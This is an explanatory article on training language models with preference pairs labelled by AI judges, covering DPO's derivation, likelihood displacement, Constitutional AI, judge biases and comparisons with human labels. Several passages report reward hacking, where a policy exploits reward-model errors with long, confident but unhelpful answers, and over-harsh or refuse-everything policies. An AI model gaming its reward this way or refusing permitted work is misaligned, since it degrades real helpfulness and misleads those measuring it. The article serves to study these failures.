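# Training language models on preference pairs labelled by AI: how it works, how it fails, and what checking outcomes adds

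## How preference pairs train a language model

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the mathematics is the same whether people or another AI model supplies the labels. When a model supplies them, the practice is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Most of the popular datasets for the simplest form of this training now have AI labels, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026).

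From each preference pair, training uses only the question, the two answers and which answer was preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

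### A model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn rewards, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are answers.

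Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with their natural logarithms. A change of one unit in the logarithm, called a nat, multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.72.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers, usually written by people, and train the model to make those answers more probable. This teaches the model to follow instructions, but Liu and colleagues note that good written answers are expensive and that for qualities such as tone, safety or creativity there is often no single correct answer to imitate.

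Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. Many people who can't write a decent poem can say which of two poems they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert extends the point to AI judges. This is an intuition about typical tasks, and it may not hold for every question. Trainers also learn less from a comparison than from a demonstration. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the other one in the pair, and both can be wrong.

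### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a trainer needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the answer with the higher score usually wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also uses one common scale of quality for all annotators, so disagreement between two annotators who value different things counts as noise.

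Nobody observes these scores, but a trainer can estimate them with a reward model, which is trained on preference labels to score any answer. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the modified model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

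The next step is to find a policy whose answers score highly. Because the reward model is an imperfect estimate, a policy trained only to maximise the score can raise it by exploiting the model's errors instead of doing the task better. This is called reward hacking. According to Lambert, the reward model's score typically keeps rising while quality, measured separately, peaks and then declines. The policy may drift towards long, confident but unhelpful answers, or repeat rare tokens that happen to score well.

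The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is most trustworthy, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

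One way to pursue this objective is reinforcement learning on scores. The policy writes answers, and a reward model (or a direct check, where one exists) scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts probability towards the better answers in small steps, using a second network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that second network and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

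### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It works because the objective above has an exact solution.

Fix a prompt. Written out, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

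$$\log \pi(y|x) - \log\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets. The obstacle is that the bracketed values, added up over all possible answers, need not make 1, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and leaves behind a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

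$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards answers with higher reward. Raising an answer's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its odds against any other answer by about 2.72, so when $\beta$ is small, even a small difference in reward shifts the probabilities a lot.

On its own the formula is not much use. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every text the model could possibly write. But the formula also runs backwards. Write $d^*(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$: the number of nats by which the best policy's log-probability for that answer exceeds the reference model's. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

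$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. The quantity nobody could compute is gone. What remains is the probability of a preference, written entirely in terms of two language models. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking it to make the observed labels as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

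$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_c) - d_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$.

Training uses four numbers for each pair: the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. It does not sample new text. The reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities and is given by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

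The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences follow a single hidden score and that the policy can represent the pattern behind them. If either assumption fails, DPO and the two-stage route can produce different policies. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. Lambert reports that several later comparisons found it slightly worse than reinforcement learning, though developers of leading models still use it extensively because it is much simpler to run.

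### One pair, worked through

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are 0, and so is the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$. The implied chance that the chosen answer wins is therefore 50%, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats relative to the reference model and lowered the rejected answer's by 3 nats. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one has about 5% of its former probability. The gap is 5 nats, so the margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The implied chance that the chosen answer wins has risen to only 62%, although the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of nearly 150. With a small $\beta$, the policy has to change a lot to register a modest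 preference.

The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows how this comes about. For a margin $m$, a training step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]$$

The terms in the bracket push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 once the margin reaches 0.5, and it falls towards 0 as the policy separates the answers. If the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, the factor rises towards 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that, because of the $\beta$ in front, the loss initially falls at a rate of $\beta/2$ per nat of gap, so lowering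 $\beta$ also shrinks the first gradients.

Over a whole dataset, the updates from different pairs partly cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an answer gains probability when it wins more often than the current policy implies. An answer that appears in no pair receives no preference signal, but its probability can still change because the model uses the same parameters for all answers and their probabilities must add up to 1.

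### Where the probability goes

The loss depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer had dropped 2 nats below the reference model and the rejected one 7 nats below, the gap would still be 5 nats and the loss still 0.474, even though the answer the labeller preferred would be much less likely than before. The formula allows this as long as the rejected answer falls further.

In practice, training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and reproduced it with just one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to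 prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

In a more practical test, the same researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, because making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop.

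Later work has measured the effect on ordinary preference data and found ways to limit it. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, another small model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 nats and that of rejected answers by 26.35. The training loss still improved, because the gap between them grew by 14.45 nats. Meanwhile, probability became concentrated on the outputs that were already most likely. When the downward push was weakened on rejected answers that were already very improbable, chosen answers instead gained 1.2 to 1.3 nats, but the gap was smaller.

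Another remedy adds a supervised term to the loss to keep the chosen answer probable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026), the implicit reward of chosen answers stayed within 0.1 of zero under such a term, while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2. Nearly all of the separation therefore came from making rejected answers less probable, and the model still lost ability on tasks the training did not target.

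### Whose answers the pairs contain

Since DPO learns from a fixed list of answers, their source matters. A pair is on-policy if its answers came from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere, such as other models or an existing dataset. In practice, people use "on-policy" loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) includes answers from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version), and Lambert notes that people stretch the term to cover the same family of models.

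The evidence that on-policy pairs train a model better than off-policy pairs is mixed. The argument for them is that they correct what the policy tends to write, while a verdict on two answers it would almost never produce may teach it little about its own mistakes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several models on both kinds of pair, labelled them all with the same preference model, and measured length-corrected win rates on a chat benchmark. One round of on-policy pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 9.5 percentage points, against 3.1 for off-policy pairs. Zephyr-7B, a weaker starting model, gained only 5.6 points from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from off-policy pairs. After that off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained a further 12.5 points from on-policy pairs and only 3.0 from more off-policy pairs.

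They suggest that a model first needs varied examples, to learn roughly what the labeller prefers, and later needs high-quality examples close to its own best answers. That fits these results, though Phi-2, the smallest of the three models, improved little with either kind of example in the first round and did slightly worse after training on its own answers.

### What the label contributes

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes preference data as pairs annotated by "a human, or a strong LLM" and uses the same loss for both. This is standard, and nothing in the formula requires treating them differently. The person who compared the two answers about South Africa may have chosen GPT-4's because it named the right president. Choosing it for its length, or for its polite advice to check a recent source, would have produced the same training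 example.

The loss takes into account which answer was marked better, but not who marked it or why, so it is calculated the same way when the label is wrong. Swapping the labels in the worked pair, which has a margin of 0.5, raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974, reverses the direction of the two pushes, and raises their weight from 0.38 to 0.62. When a policy already ranks two answers correctly, a wrong label therefore moves it more than a correct one would.

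## How an AI judge labels a pair

The DPO loss is the same whoever supplied the label, so developers can replace a human annotator with an AI judge without changing the training code. Before training, they collect prompts, sample at least two answers to each, and write instructions for the judge, another language model, on how to compare the answers. A script turns the judge's output into a label, drops the pairs that look unreliable, and saves the rest as a file of prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers. Developers can do each step in several ways, and some of their choices affect how the trained policy behaves.

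### Constitutional AI

The practice began at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of short principles about harm with 16 for each stage of training, and had a language model apply it.

The researchers started from an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would go along with harmful requests. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then prompted the same model to point out what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite it. The revision called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They did four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers together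 with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harm.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt to form a preference pair. The judge, a separate model, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two answers marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Bai and colleagues took the probabilities the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the judge gave (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, the label would be 0.75 in favour of (A).

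A fraction like this is a soft label, while a hard label is 1 or 0. Soft labels gave much better results. The researchers suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning when it assigned 0.75 to an answer, it was right about 75% of the time.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested having the judge reason before answering. This made its choices more accurate, but the reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better, so a probability of 0.99 was used in training as 0.6. This keeps the judge's choice but discards most of the information about how confident it was.

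The training set combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans. DPO did not exist yet, so the team trained a reward model on the mixture and used reinforcement learning. When they trained for too long, the policy became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Developers can make a change like this by editing a few sentences and rerunning the labelling script, whereas human annotators would have to label the pairs again.

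### Turning probabilities into a label

At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, worked out a labelling procedure for a general-purpose judge, in their case the language model PaLM 2. Their prompt contains a description of the task, some worked examples (which are optional), the text with the two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The judge's next token should then be "1" or "2". If its log-probabilities for those tokens are $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the label is their softmax:

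$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}} = \sigma(\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

Only the difference matters, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With $\ell_1 = -0.40$ and $\ell_2 = -1.25$, for example, answer 1 gets 0.70.

Some researchers call the judge twice so that it reasons before labelling a pair. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which answer is better, considering such things as coherence, accuracy and coverage. They then add the explanation to the original prompt and take the probabilities from the second call.

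They compared prompts by counting how often the AI label matched the human one, on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summarisation, they used only pairs on which the human annotators had been confident. The base prompt just asks which answer is better, and the detailed one resembles the instructions human raters usually get.

| Prompt | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
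| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |

The best prompt raised agreement over the base prompt by 1.9 percentage points on summarisation, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. With this many pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 or 0.8 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Adding eight examples to the detailed prompt had the only large effect, lowering agreement on summarisation by 7.6 points. Examples helped only with harmlessness. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge could already handle the other two tasks well enough without examples, and that adding them was a distraction. Sampling several explanations and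 averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement.

These figures come from a 2023 model. Lambert reports that developers now more commonly let the judge write out its reasoning and then state its choice. This is convenient when they can access the model only through an interface that returns text, but a single stated choice is a hard label, so getting a soft label requires several samples.

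### One pair, judged in both orders

A judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found this effect especially in smaller judges. To reduce it, they judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the two results.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.70 probability of being the better answer when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. If the developers had asked only once, they would have recorded either a fairly clear win for A or a modest win for B, depending on which order they happened to use. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55, a weak preference for A.

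The two results also give a rough idea of how much the order mattered. Their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, are 0.85 and −0.41. If the judge's view of the answers and the effect of position simply add up, the view contributes 0.22 in favour of A and being first contributes 0.63, nearly three times as much. The label of 0.55 doesn't show this, because a judge that answered 0.55 in both orders would have produced the same label.

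What happens next depends on the label format. With hard labels, A becomes the chosen answer, and DPO treats the pair like any other. With a soft label $p$ and a margin $m$, the loss becomes

$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The push on the two answers now has strength $p-\sigma(m)$. At the start of training that is 0.05, a tenth of what a hard label would give. It reaches zero when the policy's implied preference is 55%, a gap of about 2 nats with $\beta = 0.1$, whereas with a hard label it never reaches zero.

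Developers can also use a margin filter, which drops any pair whose label or score difference falls below a threshold. Requiring at least 0.6 for the winner would remove this pair. Filtering saves training time and removes many of the labels that are close to guesses, but it wastes the judge calls on dropped pairs and leaves easier comparisons.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. It cancels any preference for the first or second position, but not a preference for long answers, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

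### Scoring several answers

In pairwise judging, the judge compares answers two at a time. Four answers make six pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 12 calls. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer by itself, so four answers need four calls and their order can't affect the scores. But the judge has to apply the same standard in separate calls, and on a scale from 1 to 5, two good answers will often get the same score.

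In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score four answers to an instruction in one prompt. Lambert credits their dataset with starting the wave of open models trained with DPO. It has 63,967 instructions. For each one, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B, and sampled an answer from each. They included several sizes of the same model family because models in a family tend to write in a similar style. If all of them were good, anything trained on the data could learn to favour that style instead of quality.

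GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant and asked for a written rationale. GPT-4 saw all four answers together, which Cui and colleagues expected would keep its standard steadier. They also had it give each answer a single overall rating in a separate call, and compared reward models trained on the two kinds of score. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, the model trained on detailed scores picked the human favourite 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for the model trained on overall ratings. On three other datasets the gap was at most 1 percentage point. The detailed scores both covered four aspects and were given with the answers seen together, so it isn't clear which of these differences helped.

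DPO trains on pairs, so the scores have to be converted into pairs. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) averaged each answer's scores on the four aspects, took the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They did not always reject the lowest-scoring answer because a random pick gave more varied and more difficult comparisons. If the averages are 4.75, 4.50, 3.25 and 2.00, the answer with 4.50 has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one, and it may differ from the chosen answer by only one point on one aspect. DPO with hard labels treats that pair the same as the pair with a gap of 2.75.

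The converted dataset has 61,100 training pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Tunstall and colleagues used no human annotation to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, ahead of the 6.86 scored by Llama 2 Chat 70B, a much larger model trained on human feedback. But GPT-4 grades that benchmark and had also scored the training answers, so Zephyr may have done well partly because it had learned GPT-4's preferences.

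The research institute Ai2 used this recipe on a larger scale for *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o scored the answers, some of which came from the model being trained, and the final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Forming 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 from the same UltraFeedback answers brought no improvement on average, but adding new prompts helped. Changing the judge made little difference. When five different judges labelled answers to the same 10,000 prompts, the models trained on their labels had average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

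For nearly 20,000 of the *Tulu 3* pairs, no judge compared the answers. Each prompt contained constraints on the answer, and GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to relax one of them. The developers used an answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected answer to the original, because it did not meet all the original constraints. These pairs clearly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions. The method is inexpensive, but it works only where developers know in advance how to make an answer worse.

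*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to choose which answers to send to the judge. An algorithm picks the pairs that are predicted to improve training most. The pool of models that write the answers also matters. Using all 30 models in the pool led to an average gain of 0.112 over the starting model on the project's benchmarks, compared with 0.017 when the answers came only from the 15 largest.

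The judge can be a small model. Sun and colleagues used PairRM, a compact model built to rank answers, to label all the pairs in their comparison, including UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had already scored.

### Judging during training

A fixed set of pairs becomes outdated as the policy changes, even if the pairs start out on-policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, therefore moved the judge into the training loop. At each step the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, so every pair is on-policy. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and DPO immediately updates the policy on the result.

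When human raters compared summaries from this online version with those from ordinary DPO, they preferred the online version 63.7% of the time and the ordinary one 7.7%, with ties for the rest. Ordinary DPO also started to get worse after about 3,500 steps. However, it used existing human labels, so the two versions differed in both who labelled the answers and where the answers came from. The experiment shows that the two changes together worked better, but not how much each contributed.

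The online method also makes it easy to change what the policy learns. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the quality was still higher than before training. However, the judge has to run throughout training. With batches of 128 prompts and each pair judged in both orders, each training step needs 256 judgements.

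Lee and colleagues went further and did without pairs. In the usual form of RLAIF, a reward model learns from the judge's labels and then scores answers during reinforcement learning. Since it learned from answers that the policy wrote at the beginning, it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In direct RLAIF, the judge itself scores each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of those scores, weighted by probability:

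$$s(y|x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i|y,x)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the weighted average is 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1, which here gives about 0.36. Because of the averaging, two answers can get different rewards even if the judge would give both a 7 when limited to a single number.

On summarisation, human evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the version with a reward model 60% of the time, with a small PaLM 2 model as the judge in both. Direct RLAIF avoids the work of building a dataset and has no reward model to become outdated. But the judge has to score every answer the policy writes, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large. A large judge takes less compute in the usual form, because it labels each pair once and is then no longer needed. Direct scoring also exposes the judge's own rating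 to reward hacking.

### Recent practice

AI labels appeal largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs at least about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the labelling process. A small team had fine-tuned two models for Cantonese, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and found that this had damaged their reasoning. The smaller model left the space reserved for its reasoning empty 64.5% of the time. The team had no money for human preference labels, so they used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Each model wrote four answers to each of 60,850 prompts, and the team sent every answer to Gemini separately.

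Gemini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness of the reasoning, completeness of the final answer, use of natural Cantonese in the reasoning, and overall quality. The 243,400 judgements for one model would cost about $2,400 at Lambert's upper figure of one cent each, compared with about $243,000 for the same number of human labels at a dollar each.

The researchers combined three of these ratings with an automatic check of the reasoning's language and with the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. They paired the best eligible answer with the worst of the other three, and kept the pair only if the combined scores differed by at least 1.0 and the chosen answer was longer. This left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model, about one for every five prompts, and 14,679 for the larger one. They then trained each model on its pairs using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. The stage used no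 human preference labels, but the selection of pairs depended on length and language as well as the judge's ratings.

The team added an instruction to be extremely detailed for two of the four answers, expecting these to be better. But for the smaller model, Gemini picked the plain version on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed version on 19.9%. If the team had labelled the detailed answer in each pair as better, many labels would have been wrong by Gemini's standard.

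As intended, DPO got the smaller model to fill in its reasoning again. It also raised the model's average on a Cantonese benchmark from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. But the rule about length made the models worse at following instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after it, and to 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to their selection procedure, which rewarded longer answers and gave no credit for following instructions. The judge could not have corrected for this when the instruction was in the system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), because it received only the user's last message and the answer. For the final stage of training, the team switched to rewards from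 automatic checks.

Large companies disclose less about their labels. Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Claude's Constitution* presented the principles as a way to give a model explicit values, which are easier to understand and adjust than values implied by a mass of human feedback. The current version, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the document's "crucial role" in training. That role has grown beyond labelling pairs. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes training Claude on documents that reflect the constitution, on examples of good responses to difficult questions, and in varied reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI has published a comparable document, the Model Spec, since 2024.

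Developers still use human labels alongside AI feedback. According to Lambert, NVIDIA has combined human preference data from Scale AI with AI feedback for its Nemotron models, and leading laboratories regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expect to add human labels as a project grows.

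## How AI labels compare with human labels, and what scale changes

AI labels can be "as good as" human labels in three senses. The AI judge may pick the same answer as human annotators on most pairs, a policy trained on its labels may be as good as one trained on human labels, or the labels may reflect what the model's eventual users want. Agreement with annotators is the easiest to measure, because it needs only a set of pairs that people have already labelled, but it doesn't guarantee the other two.

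Which sense matters depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles. As an extension, a label applies the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to consider, so they can overrule any label they disagree with. As evidence, it supports a belief about the world (this answer is false) or about a community (most people would find this offensive). As authority, it settles how the model should behave because the annotators are a representative sample of the population, and the designers have reason to follow it even when they disagree.

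These roles call for different checks. Designers who want annotators to extend the designers' own judgement can test them on examples the designers have labelled, and treat disagreement between annotators as noise. Coyne argues that if annotators have authority, they need not agree with one another, and that how the designers chose them matters much more.

An AI judge fits the extension role well, as in Constitutional AI, where it applied the developers' principles. It can also provide evidence, if someone has checked its accuracy. But it can't have authority in Coyne's sense, because a language model is not a sample of the population. Even a judge that perfectly predicted how a representative panel would vote would only provide evidence of that vote.

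### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly, using models from 2023. They used three existing datasets with human labels: 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and over 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2 Large, the largest PaLM 2 model, labelled the same pairs. For each set of labels, the researchers trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that started from PaLM 2 Extra Small. The labels were almost the only difference between the two policies.

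Human raters then ranked answers from the policies and from the starting model, which was the baseline. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately because many answers were equally safe.

| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, preferred to baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| Summarisation, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpfulness, preferred to baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
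| Helpfulness, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Harmlessness, answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The small differences on summarisation and helpfulness were not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summarisation and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels was significantly better. But the harmlessness measure doesn't penalise unhelpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score very well.

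The policies trained on AI labels and human labels both wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters respectively, against 132. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates at equal length, both policies lost more than half of their advantage over the baseline. They also noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. Blind ratings of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

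A much smaller judge also worked. When PaLM 2 Extra Small, a model the same size as the policy, labelled the summaries, raters preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time. For helpfulness, a policy trained by direct RLAIF, with the starting model as the judge, beat the baseline 66% of the time. A stronger judge therefore can't fully explain the gains.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, about eleven times as much. The AI figure covers two calls to GPT-4 at 2023 prices, one for each order of the answers. The human figure covers reading 304 words at a commercial annotation service's rate, but not the cost of training the annotators. The gap has since widened to a factor of at least 100, according to Lambert's estimates for 2026.

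Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement. The policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. Lee and colleagues tried only one way of combining the two kinds of label. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, tested a more careful one. They ran the AI judge on pairs that already had reliable labels, estimated how much its errors changed the DPO loss on those pairs, and subtracted that estimate from the loss on the pairs that only the judge had labelled.

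In the summarisation test, reliable labels made up 20% of the data, and the judge was a small model deliberately altered to favour long summaries. Ordinary DPO on the mixture produced summaries that beat the reference ones 71.8% of the time. The correction raised this to 74.6%, and using reliable labels throughout gave 81.6%. The "reliable" labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of people, and the same model graded the results. When GPT-6 Luna graded them instead, the three figures were 71.9%, 74.1% and 77.2%. The correction still helped, but the advantage of reliable labels throughout over ordinary DPO shrank by nearly half.

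### What agreement predicts

Human annotators agree with each other on about 73% to 77% of the pairs in the summarisation dataset. PaLM 2 Large agrees with human annotators on 78.0%, so it appears to be as consistent with people as they are with one another. The comparison probably overstates the model's agreement, though, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

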